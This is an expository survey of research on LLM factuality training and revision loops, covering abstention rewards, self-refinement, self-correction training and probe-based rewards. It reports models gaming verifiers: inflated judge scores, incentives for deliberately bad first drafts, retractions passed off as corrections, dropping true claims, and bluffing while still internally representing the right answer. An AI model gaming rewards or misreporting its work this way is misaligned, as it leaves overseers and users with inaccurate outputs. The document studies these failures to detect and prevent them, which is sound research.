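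*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with λ = 1 and compared this with a binary reward that gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. The binary reward cannot teach abstention, because if one sampled answer is "I don't know" and the other is wrong, both earn −1 and GRPO has no difference to learn from. Setting λ = 1 gives three reward levels, so the abstention scores higher than the wrong answer. In groups that also contained a right answer, abstention became less common during training, as it should.

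The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The model answered the questions both with and without documents from a search.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With documents: untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents: binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents: TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Without documents: untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
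| Without documents: binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Without documents: TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

With documents, TruthRL gave 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the binary reward. That is almost four errors avoided for each right answer lost, a good trade for most users. The loss of right answers was larger on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. Without documents, the share of right answers there fell from 16.4% to 8.2%, although the share of wrong answers also fell, from 83.6% to 16.0%. Wei and colleagues summarise their results with a truthfulness score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Because this score equals the average reward in training, it is expected to rise, and the separate figures are more informative.

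Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty for a wrong answer at −1 and varied the reward, a, for "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right, p, is greater than (1 + a)/2. They trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite 2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen3 4B answered 67.5% correctly. Each cell in the last two columns gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

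| Reward for "I don't know" | Accuracy needed | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The threshold explains most of this pattern. At −0.5, even a random guess among four options breaks even, and neither model abstained. Granite's abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% when the required accuracy rose from 37.5% to 50%, slightly above its starting accuracy. Qwen's accuracy was still above the required level at 65%, and it kept answering more than half the questions.

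However, Qwen gained less from abstaining than the TruthRL models did. Without training, but with the option to abstain, it answered 65.4% of the questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly. After training with a reward of 0.3, it gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 17 fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 71% to 82%, so it chose when to abstain better than at random. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

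A model also has to abstain occasionally before a reward can encourage it. On open-ended mathematics problems, the untrained Granite model almost never abstained, and with a reward of −0.25 it never learned to. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a reward that subtracts a fixed penalty for every answer. If the model answers in every sampled output for a question, the penalty lowers all the rewards equally, and the group baseline cancels it out. Jha and colleagues got around this by first training Granite to answer "I don't know" on a random 30% of medical questions. After further training on mathematics with a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and its right answers from 46% to 35%.

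### Making abstention selective

Some questions can't be answered because they leave out necessary information. A developer who can label these questions can reward abstention on them and penalise it on others. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), Liang, Zhai and Kang trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way. One of their unanswerable questions asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. The model gets 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" to such a question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. It loses 1 point if it says "I don't know" to a question that has an answer.

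Adding the penalty cut refusals of answerable questions from 36.2% to 20.4% and raised accuracy on them from 46.1% to 57.2%, but it also reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, from 82.4% to 68.1%.

The extra reward for an explanation was less effective by itself. When the researchers skipped the initial training on worked examples, the model still declined 65.1% of the unanswerable questions, which it could do with a fixed phrase, but it correctly explained the problem in only 8.5% of cases. With the worked examples, it explained the problem correctly in 55.1% of cases.

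Another option is to leave the generator unchanged and train a second model to decide which of its answers to show. Terven and colleagues did this for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training the selector on 8,000 answers that a program had marked right or wrong. They compared it with a filter based on the original model's confidence, averaging results over two levels of required accuracy, 65% and 85%. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the selector showed answers to more questions than the filter did (30.9% versus 20.2%), and a smaller share of those answers were wrong (14.5% versus 23.0%). It improved on both measures because it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

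The selector did not transfer well to a second dataset, NQ-Open, where it beat the confidence filter but scored below a system that always abstains. Terven and colleagues also trained the generator itself with several versions of an abstention reward, but the results varied too much between runs to show whether any version was better than another.

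## Revision loops that leave the model unchanged

Most of the shortcuts described so far arose in training, which changes a model's weights. A revision loop leaves the weights unchanged, but each new draft still depends on the verifier's latest score and comments. Over several rounds, the text can drift towards whatever the verifier scores highly. When scores rise without any improvement in quality, researchers call it in-context reward hacking, because it happens within the model's context window, which here holds the earlier drafts and the verifier's feedback.

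### The essay-editing experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, gave the first controlled demonstration. They had a language model revise 23 human-written college application essays five times each. Acting as judge, the model scored the essay from 1 to 10 using a rubric on grammar, depth, detail and style, and suggested improvements. The same model then acted as author and used these comments to write the next version. They also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays on the same rubric. Three people scored each version, and nobody saw more than one version from the same series of revisions.

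With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge scored the revised essays much higher, but the human scores stagnated, then fell in the last round. The human scores kept rising along with the judge's only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was smaller, and the human scores were rising by the later rounds.

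The first judge inflated its scores because of what it had read before scoring, which included its own earlier advice and the author's response to it. When the researchers had another copy of GPT-3.5 score each essay with the same rubric but without the dialogue history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. If GPT-3.5 overrated the kind of prose it writes, this second copy would have inflated its scores too.

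Pan and colleagues also varied whether each role saw one or three previous rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Sharing the history therefore seems to matter more than its length. They suggest that two copies of a model reading the same dialogue misread the rubric in the same way, so the author writes text that the judge wrongly rewards.

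A simpler explanation would be that the judge treats each revision as an improvement, but a judge shown three rounds would do this regardless of what the author was shown. However, with only 23 essays per setting, the test could have missed a real gap.

Pan and colleagues describe two related studies from the same year. In one, a model revised tweets to increase engagement and made them more toxic. In the other, a model's scores became more inflated as self-refinement continued. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found that models reflecting on a low reward discovered ways to cheat that they almost never found in single attempts. However, only cheating could earn a high reward in those tasks.

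Loops built in 2026 can still fail this way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent loop in which a wording change that added no meaning raised the judge's score. The developers had tuned that judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

### Judges that share the writer's conversation

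Nobody seems to have repeated the essay experiment with current models, but later studies have examined the effect of shared history. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rate the same output either in a fresh conversation or in the one that produced it. In one task, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness, and tests showed which patches worked.

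In a fresh conversation, the model rated a working patch above a failing one in about 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when it rated the patch later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Ratings rose most for failing patches. Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect alone.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they did correct in text from elsewhere. The average failure rate was 64.5%.

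Reviewing work in a new session removes one source of bias, but it does not make a model good at finding errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 programs, documents and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same model review them. The model found 27% of the errors in a new session and 28% in a single review in the original session. The new session clearly outperformed only a second review in the original session, which found 23% of the errors and raised more false alarms. Song first reported a wider advantage, but narrowed the claim after excluding a run whose records he could not verify.

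### A second look without new evidence

The simplest revision loop, called intrinsic self-correction, asks the model to reconsider its answer without search or an outside judge. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) tested one round of it on five models with three kinds of question and three word games.

The first kind was satisfiability, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The others were difficult reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Extra Hard and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The table gives the results for two of the models. For every 100 questions, "fixed" is the number of wrong answers the model made right, and "broken" is the number of right answers it made wrong.

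| Questions | Claude Haiku 4.5: accuracy | Fixed / broken | Gemini Pro: accuracy | Fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 75.6% → 93.6% | 17.9 / 0.0 | 97.0% → 100% | 3.0 / 0.0 |
| Reasoning, open answers | 28.8% → 31.9% | 9.9 / 6.8 | 80.9% → 82.3% | 1.8 / 0.4 |
| Reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 12.8 / 13.3 | 84.0% → 85.1% | 4.0 / 2.9 |
| Expert knowledge | 11.0% → 13.5% | 11.0 / 8.5 | 34.2% → 35.4% | 10.6 / 9.3 |

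(The Gemini results are for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, except on expert knowledge, where they are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

Pooled across the five models, self-correction significantly improved results on every benchmark. On satisfiability, it turned at most 2.1 right answers per 100 into wrong ones in any model. On expert knowledge, Claude Haiku initially answered 11 of every 100 questions correctly and overturned 8.5 of those answers, but its score still rose by 2.5 points. At such low accuracy, many of its initial right answers were probably lucky guesses. In the word game Codenames, the same model replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell.

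Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate the 23 types of reasoning problem by how easily someone could check an answer. Types rated easier to check tended to gain more from self-correction (rank correlation 0.65). Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points on average, while sports questions lost 2.5 and film recommendations lost 4.3.

This suggests that the results for satisfiability will not carry over to facts. A model can check a proposed solution against the logical formula itself, but when it rechecks Clara Venning's year of birth, it can draw only on the same memory it used the first time. Asking about each fact separately can retrieve more from that memory, as Chain-of-Verification showed, but cannot supply a date the model never learned. Stav and colleagues did not test long factual texts.

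Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that without an outside signal, rereading an answer cannot reduce uncertainty about the right one. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, a second pass changed the accuracy of five models by at most 1.4 points, about as much as sampling a new answer would. When the models inferred a film's rating from a review, a second pass raised squared error by 5% to 29% for all five. Human annotators given the same instructions improved on both tasks.

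The information argument cannot fully explain this, because those people and the models that improved on satisfiability had no outside signal either. More work on a question can help if the question itself contains what is needed to check the answer. Most of the models in this study date from 2024, but Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for two GPT-5 models.

On open-ended tasks, how much a model improves its answer depends heavily on locating the fault. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems from fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best of 34 models, scored about 31% and gained only 1.8 points over five turns of unaided revision. When told which requirements its answers had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%.

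The models could evidently do much of the task once they had the checklist. But the feedback and the final score came from that same checklist, so the near-perfect scores partly measure how well a model meets criteria it has already seen. A fact-checking loop has the same problem if the verifier that writes the feedback also grades the result.

### A loop with a sound verifier

Feedback is more valuable when the check behind it is hard to fool. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) gave five models 200 pairs of programs and asked them to prove that the two programs in each pair behave identically. The model divides the programs into fragments, states how the corresponding fragments relate, and shows that these claims together imply equivalence. A checker tests each step, and a solver looks for counterexamples to any claim the model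 assumes without proof.

Across the 1,000 combinations of model and task, 56.4% of first attempts passed. With feedback from the checker and solver, the figure rose to 79.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 improved most, from 54.5% to 97.5%.

Not all of this improvement came from better reasoning. The first figure is for a single attempt. The second is for the best of up to three proofs, after the model had also corrected formatting errors and tried to prove its assumptions. Of the 303 failed attempts that led to a successful proof, 126 had failed because the checker could not read them.

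The workflow must also have lost about 70 proofs that had passed at first. Those 303 recoveries should have raised the number of successes from 564 to 867, but only 797 tasks ended with a valid proof. The losses probably occurred because the model fills in its assumptions before the next check, which can introduce new errors.

This check has three properties that open-ended fact-checking lacks. One is soundness, which means that the checker passes only valid proofs. The solver is sound only within limits, because it follows loops for a fixed number of steps. Within those limits, extra attempts are safe, whereas with a fallible fact-checker they also give false claims more chances to pass. The models were less reliable than the solver even on these formal claims. When Wang and colleagues asked them to judge individual claims, the models accepted 27 of the 411 that the solver had refuted.

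The statement to prove is also fixed, so the model cannot pass by proving something weaker about the programs. In a fact-checking loop, a generator can replace "born in 1921" with "born in the early 1920s". The models still found a way to do less work. In GPT-6-Luna's successful proofs after feedback, assumptions that the model left unproved covered 76% of the program statements. This did not weaken the conclusion, because the solver checked the assumptions.

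In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), the statement is not fixed. Models translate a puzzle into a logic program, run a solver on it and revise the program, which raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%. But a program can run without errors and still describe the wrong puzzle, and the paper also reports false acceptances.

The last property is feedback that identifies the specific error. The proof checker identifies the step that failed, and 79% of the proofs with a rejected step led to a successful one. When a fact-checker reports that it found no evidence for a claim, the model knows which claim is in question, but the claim may be false or the search may have missed something.

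### When another round helps

A revision can fix a wrong answer or damage a right one. Let a be the share of answers that are right beforehand, f the share of wrong answers that a round fixes, and d the share of right answers that it damages. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)f − ad

which is positive only when a is below f/(f + d). Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, and Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, both use this relation. The table applies it to two of Zhang's results and to the proof study, treating its whole workflow as one round.

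| Case | Right before | Fixed (f) | Damaged (d) | Break-even | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic problems | 17% | 35% | 19% | 65% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no questions | 89% | 35% | 5% | 87% | 88% |
| Five models, proofs with feedback | 56% | 69% | 12% | 85% | 80% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because it started with far more right answers. Across 29 open-weight models, Zhang found that revision without new evidence lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on the yes-or-no questions, but in only 10 of 28 on arithmetic. The runs used different settings, so these counts are a rough guide.

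If f and d stay constant, each round moves accuracy towards the break-even level in smaller and smaller steps. In practice f probably also falls, because the remaining errors are harder. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested up to three rounds on two Qwen3 models and found that the first brought most of the improvement. Later rounds added little and sometimes slightly lowered the results.

Revising every answer regardless of the verifier's verdict can severely reduce accuracy. Wu and colleagues deliberately gave a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, a mismatched revision prompt, and five rounds of revision cut its accuracy on arithmetic problems from 70.0% to 11.6%. A better verifier did not help when the loop did not use its verdicts. With a suitable prompt, five rounds raised the same model's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%.

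One safeguard is to keep the old answer unless the new one is clearly better. In Wu and colleagues' version, the verifier votes eight times on each answer, and a revision replaces the current answer only if it wins at least five more votes. Across seven settings, this never scored more than about two points below making no revisions. It also gave up some of the benefit of revising, reaching 81.0% in one setting where five full rounds reached 87.5%.

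A rising pass rate is not enough to justify another round of revision. If a verifier passes a share u of wrong answers and has Youden's index J, the overall pass rate is u + Ja, where a is the share of answers that are right. If J is positive and revision leaves u and J unchanged, the pass rate can rise only if accuracy does. But revision can change the verifier's error rates, for example by making the text vaguer or by giving the verifier a shared history, and the pass rate can then rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a verifier passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and 70% of the answers are right. The pass rate is 66%. If revision lowers accuracy to 60% but leads the verifier to pass half of the wrong answers, while it still passes 90% of the right ones, the pass rate rises to 74%.

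Another round of revision is therefore most likely to help when many answers are still wrong and the feedback locates the error or supplies evidence for a different answer. It does little when the model has no new evidence and no way to check its answer from the question, or when earlier rounds have already fixed what the model can fix. It tends to make answers worse when most are already right, when the prompt pushes the model to change something, or when the verifier rejects true claims because its search found nothing.

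The formula also assumes that every question still has an answer after the revision. In long texts, a generator often deletes or weakens a claim instead, as the models that revised paper paragraphs did. Deleting false claims raises factual precision even when f, the share of errors replaced by the truth, is zero.

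## Training a model to correct its own claims

When a revision loop fails because the model revises badly, developers can try to train it to revise better. The simplest way is to have the model answer a question, ask it to check and rewrite its answer, and reward it if the second version is right. But the model then gets the same reward for fixing a mistake as for copying a first answer that was already right.

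### When the second attempt repeats the first

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now long out of date. They used mathematics problems with known answers, so the verifier could check answers exactly. Before training, asking the model to look for errors lowered its accuracy from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

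Rewarding a model's second attempt raised the accuracy of both attempts but did not widen the gap between them, because the model soon began to repeat its first answer. Kumar and colleagues explain that the model can earn the same reward on the training problems either by learning to fix its mistakes or by learning to give the best first answer it can and keep it. Only learning to fix mistakes helps when the first answer to a new problem is wrong.

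Training the model to imitate good revisions, including some right answers left unchanged, had a similar result. The model scored 55.0% on both attempts and never turned a wrong answer into a right one. The final answers did improve, so none of this is reward hacking, but the model did not learn to revise.

Their method, SCoRe, trains the model in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and applies a strong KL penalty to the first. The model therefore has little room to improve its first answer and has to earn the reward by changing it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total is

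r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

| First attempt → second attempt | Total reward | Total with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 + α | 11 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 − α | −9 |

A wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 1 + α, while two right answers earn 2, so the first sequence earns more whenever α is greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. A model trained on this total could therefore get more reward by writing a bad first draft and then correcting it.

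SCoRe guards against deliberately weak first drafts by crediting each attempt only with its own part of the reward. The first attempt earns r₁ and the second earns r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁). A wrong first attempt loses a point and gets no credit for any bonus the second attempt earns by improving on it. The second stage of training also keeps a KL penalty on both attempts. The results showed no sign of deliberately weak drafts, since accuracy rose to 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second.

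Because r₁ is already fixed when the model writes its second attempt, the bonus mainly increases the difference in reward between a right and a wrong second attempt, from 1 to 11. Removing the bonus reduced the accuracy gain between attempts from 4.4 to 2.6 percentage points, and removing the first training stage instead reduced it to 2.2.

In mathematics, most of the benefit came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model did this to 15.8 of every 100 answers before training and to 1.4 afterwards. The number it changed from wrong to right rose only from 4.6 to 5.8, although it also had fewer wrong answers left to fix. The researchers tested programming problems with Gemini 1.0 Pro, and there more of the benefit came from corrections, which rose from 7.9 to 15.2 per 100.

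### Bad drafts as a source of reward

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, show what can happen when the first attempt shares in a reward for improvement. They trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write and revise Python programs. The scores r₁ and r₂ were the shares of unit tests that each program passed, and both attempts received the same combined reward:

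γr₁ + (r₂ − r₁)

With γ = 0, the reward depends only on the improvement from the first program to the second. The models' first programs got worse during training, because a lower r₁ makes that improvement larger. With γ = 1, the reward depends only on the second program, and the two attempts again became nearly identical. Cho and colleagues settled on γ = 0.5.

Even this value leaves some incentive for bad drafts. The reward becomes r₂ − 0.5r₁, so two perfect programs earn 0.5, while a complete failure followed by a perfect program earns 1. A good draft can still earn more on average because it makes a good second program more likely. In the main test, the second program was right after 96% of the right first programs and after 20% of the wrong ones. If each program is scored as either right or wrong, a right draft would earn 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46 on average and a wrong one 0.20. This advantage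 shrinks as the model gets better at correcting itself, and a wrong draft would earn more if the model learned to fix more than 46% of its wrong programs.

The trained Qwen model improved from 45.0% on the first attempt to 54.2% on the second. SCoRe's first stage had failed on the same model. Before training, Qwen made almost no changes in 93% of the cases where its second program was wrong, compared with 32% for Gemini. Cho and colleagues suggest that when the two attempts are nearly identical, a penalty that keeps the first from changing also keeps the second from changing. In their experiments, the reward fell to zero.

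### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

A model that revises its answers also has to judge whether they need changing, and a developer can reward that judgement separately. In *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model solves a mathematics problem, checks the solution, and tries again until it judges its answer correct. One version of the reward gives each solution and each check's verdict +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. Training compares each step only with steps that follow the same record of successes and failures, such as corrections made after one failed attempt, so the model gains no advantage by failing first.

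Ma and colleagues also compared two ways for a model to check its answers. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved the problem again, it accepted 91% of right answers and rejected 57% of wrong ones. When it examined the answer without solving the problem again, it accepted 83% of right answers and rejected 68% of wrong ones. The two methods have almost the same Youden's index (0.48 and 0.51), but solving the problem again makes the model more likely to accept its own answer. The researchers chose the second method for training.

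In the headline result, imitating 3,111 worked examples raised this model's accuracy from 51.0% to 81.6%. Reinforcement learning then added two to three points. However, the model started as a base model that had not learned to follow instructions, and the standard instruction-tuned version already scored 83.2%. Llama 3.1 8B gives a better idea of the benefit because it already followed instructions. It improved from 48.0% to 49.6% with the examples and to 55.0% with a reward for the final answer alone.

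*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to proofs written in ordinary language. A program cannot check these exactly, so the verifier is itself a language model. It lists the faults in a proof and scores the proof 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has fatal ones.

At first, training rewarded the verifier only for matching the scores that human experts had given. It could get the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. In a fact-checking loop, invented faults would lead the generator to change true claims. Shao and colleagues trained a second verifier to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. But the second verifier supplied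 both the reward and this measurement, so part of the rise may not reflect better fault-finding.

When the generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weights the proof's score at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. The self-assessment has to match the verifier's score and describe the faults accurately. The table assumes that the description of faults gets full marks.

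| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model receives some reward for admitting a failure, but always less than for writing a better proof. Unlike a large bonus for improvement, this reward creates no incentive to fail first.

The reward measures agreement with the verifier, so a proof with a flaw that both models miss earns the full 1.00. Shao and colleagues reduced this risk by checking each proof many times, and human experts graded the final results. With up to 64 checks per proof and repeated revision, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof.

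### Rewards from a model's internal activations

Checking a factual claim usually requires a search for evidence, which is expensive during training. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, replaced the searches with probes. They trained Google's 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-12B-IT, and estimate that computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes, while web searches alone would have cost $344,000.

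To create the probes, they had Gemma write long, detailed answers to about 21,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about five million claims from the answers and checked them by web search. It found 23% unsupported. The system then works as follows:

1. One probe marks the words that make up each claim.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false. The system flags the claim if this is at least 0.7.
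3. Gemma decides whether to maintain, retract or correct the flagged claim, and writes a short passage to continue the text. Prasad and colleagues call this passage an intervention.
4. A third probe scores corrections and a fourth scores retractions. Both learned from Gemini's grades of earlier interventions.

In one answer, Gemma described a Supreme Court case as involving a raid on a logging operation. In its intervention, it wrote that this was wrong and that the government had seized company records. After inventing a scientific paper, it wrote that it was not familiar with the paper and advised the reader to check the citation.

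Before training, only 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions were sound. The researchers expected training to favour retraction because it is easier, so they set the maximum reward at 0.95 for a correction and about 0.62 for a retraction. They also used an adjustable penalty on retractions to aim for 60 corrections to 40 retractions. The original Gemma also judged each intervention, and those that were vague or did not fit the text received no reward.

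During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. If they instead read the trained model's own activations, its internal representations could shift until the probes scored false claims as true, with no improvement in the text. With a frozen copy, the trained model can influence the reward only through the words it writes. It can still learn wording that the probes score too highly, as it could with any other verifier.

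After training, Prasad and colleagues also ran the probes on the trained model's own activations to choose the best of 32 interventions. The success rates were almost the same as when they used the frozen copy's activations, so 360 training steps had not noticeably changed how the probes ranked interventions.

### How much of the improvement was correction

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, from 17.5 to 7.4 false claims per answer. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 percentage points of this reduction to the trained model's better drafts, 35 to having interventions in the text, and 13 to interventions that resolved an error.

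| Source of the change | False claims per answer | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Better drafts | −1.8 | 10 |
| Fewer errors with interventions in the text | −6.2 | 35 |
| False claims corrected | −1.2 | 7 |
| False claims retracted | −1.9 | 11 |
| True claims wrongly changed | +0.9 | −5 |
| Total | −10.2 | 58 |

Corrections therefore account for only about 7 of the 58 points. The largest part came from errors the model avoided once its answer contained interventions. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming more cautious after reading its own retractions and corrections.

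Much of this effect occurs without training the generator. When the researchers used the same detection probes with the untrained Gemma and inserted its interventions into the text, false claims fell by 31%. Fewer errors elsewhere in the answer accounted for 26 of those 31 points.

The extra caution did not make the answers much shorter. The number of claims per answer fell from 63.6 to 59.1, a smaller drop than in false claims, but the count does not measure whether the remaining claims became vaguer. Gemini also rated the trained model's answers better than the original model's in 50.9% of comparisons, but those answers contained no interventions.

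The 10-point improvement from better drafts is more surprising, because training rewarded only the interventions. The drafts contained almost exactly as many claims as before, so the model had not just learned to say less. The model also gets no direct reward for planting errors to correct later, because the reward for an intervention is never credited to the draft that precedes it.

### Signs of gaming

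Some of the trained model's behaviour follows the reward more closely than the reward's purpose. The clearest example is that it stopped defending true claims. Before training, it kept 29% to 43% of the true claims that the probes had wrongly flagged, depending on the run. After training, it kept none of them, and instead retracted each one or replaced it with a false "correction". Maintaining a claim received no reward, and training tends to eliminate unrewarded options. Abstention also disappeared when its reward was too low.

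The scoring probes could not discourage this, because they were trained only on interventions for unsupported claims and had no category for wrongly changing a true claim. SCoRe's bonus, by contrast, heavily penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one. A model trained to revise can thus learn to never change its answer or to always change it, depending on which earns more reward.

Early in training, the model also moved towards retracting false claims, which is easier than correcting them. Over the first 60 steps, the share of detected false claims that it properly retracted rose from 13% to 50%, while the share it corrected fell from 4% to 3%. The balance later shifted towards correction, probably because the penalty on retractions increased. By step 360, with a single attempt at each intervention, the model retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

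That penalty may have encouraged retractions that look like corrections. Gemini graded seven of the paper's 20 randomly chosen interventions as "Fixed", but at least five of those only deny the original claim and add something general. One intervention retracted a 1984 book that the model had invented and attributed to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It added that his main contributions had appeared in research papers, but didn't name the 1984 paper that made him famous in the field. Another replaced an invented perfumer with a remark about the company's use of Brazilian ingredients.

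These are retractions with a true but general statement attached. The reward rules allowed up to 0.65 for such an intervention as a correction, even if it failed a strict test for specific content, but at most 0.62, minus any penalty, for an open retraction. Seven examples are too few to estimate how common this was, but the 7 points for corrections probably include some retractions.

The evaluation would also miss some kinds of gaming. The probes learned to predict Gemini's grades, and Gemini then graded the final interventions with the same instructions, so an error that both the probes and Gemini missed would count as an improvement. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes large systematic errors less likely, but they had no independent reference verifier for the full results.

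Putting interventions in the text can also cause new errors. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken intervention contradicted the premise of the question and made the rest of the answer go wrong. In the answer about the Supreme Court case, the model later wrote that it did not know the case, then alternated between discussing it and retracting what it had written.

Even so, the probes were better than the model's written judgements for choosing interventions. With one intervention per claim, the untrained Gemma properly corrected or retracted 17% of the detected false claims. Using the probes to choose the best of 256 interventions doubled this to 34%, while using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10 raised it only to 22%. When the researchers used such ratings as the training reward in an earlier experiment, the model hallucinated more.

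### Honest or merely undetected

Training a model against a truthfulness probe could make it more truthful, or teach it to produce falsehoods that the probe does not detect. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in their experiment, learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes, but they add that this could change with more training.

Bottman and Oblomkov found related evidence in the logic task where some rewards taught a model to bluff. They fitted a probe to the model's activations before training, and it could still identify the right answer after the model's answers became dishonest. The model had therefore stopped reporting information that it still represented internally. However, the reward never depended on the probe, so training put no pressure on the model to hide that information. The experiment suggests that a probe can remain useful as a monitor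 when it plays no part in the reward, but it does not test whether the probe would stay accurate if it were used as a reward.

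## Detecting verifier gaming during training

Exploiting a verifier raises a model's training score just as real improvement does, so the score alone can't distinguish them. Developers can check by scoring a sample of the same outputs with a reference verifier, a stronger or independent one that isn't used to compute the reward. The improvement is probably real if both scores rise, but if the training score keeps rising while the reference score stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the training verifier's mistakes.

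### Two training verifiers and a panel

The fullest account of this method is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which researchers at the data company Scale AI published in May 2026. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria, such as naming at least three symptoms of a disease. A language model judged which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the combined weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

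The study compared a weak training verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference verifier was a panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel judged the same answers by the same criteria as the training verifier, so any gap between their scores came from differences in their verdicts.

Before training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of the criteria in both medicine and science. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were false acceptances. In science, it wrongly accepted 20% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4%.

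### The exploitation rate

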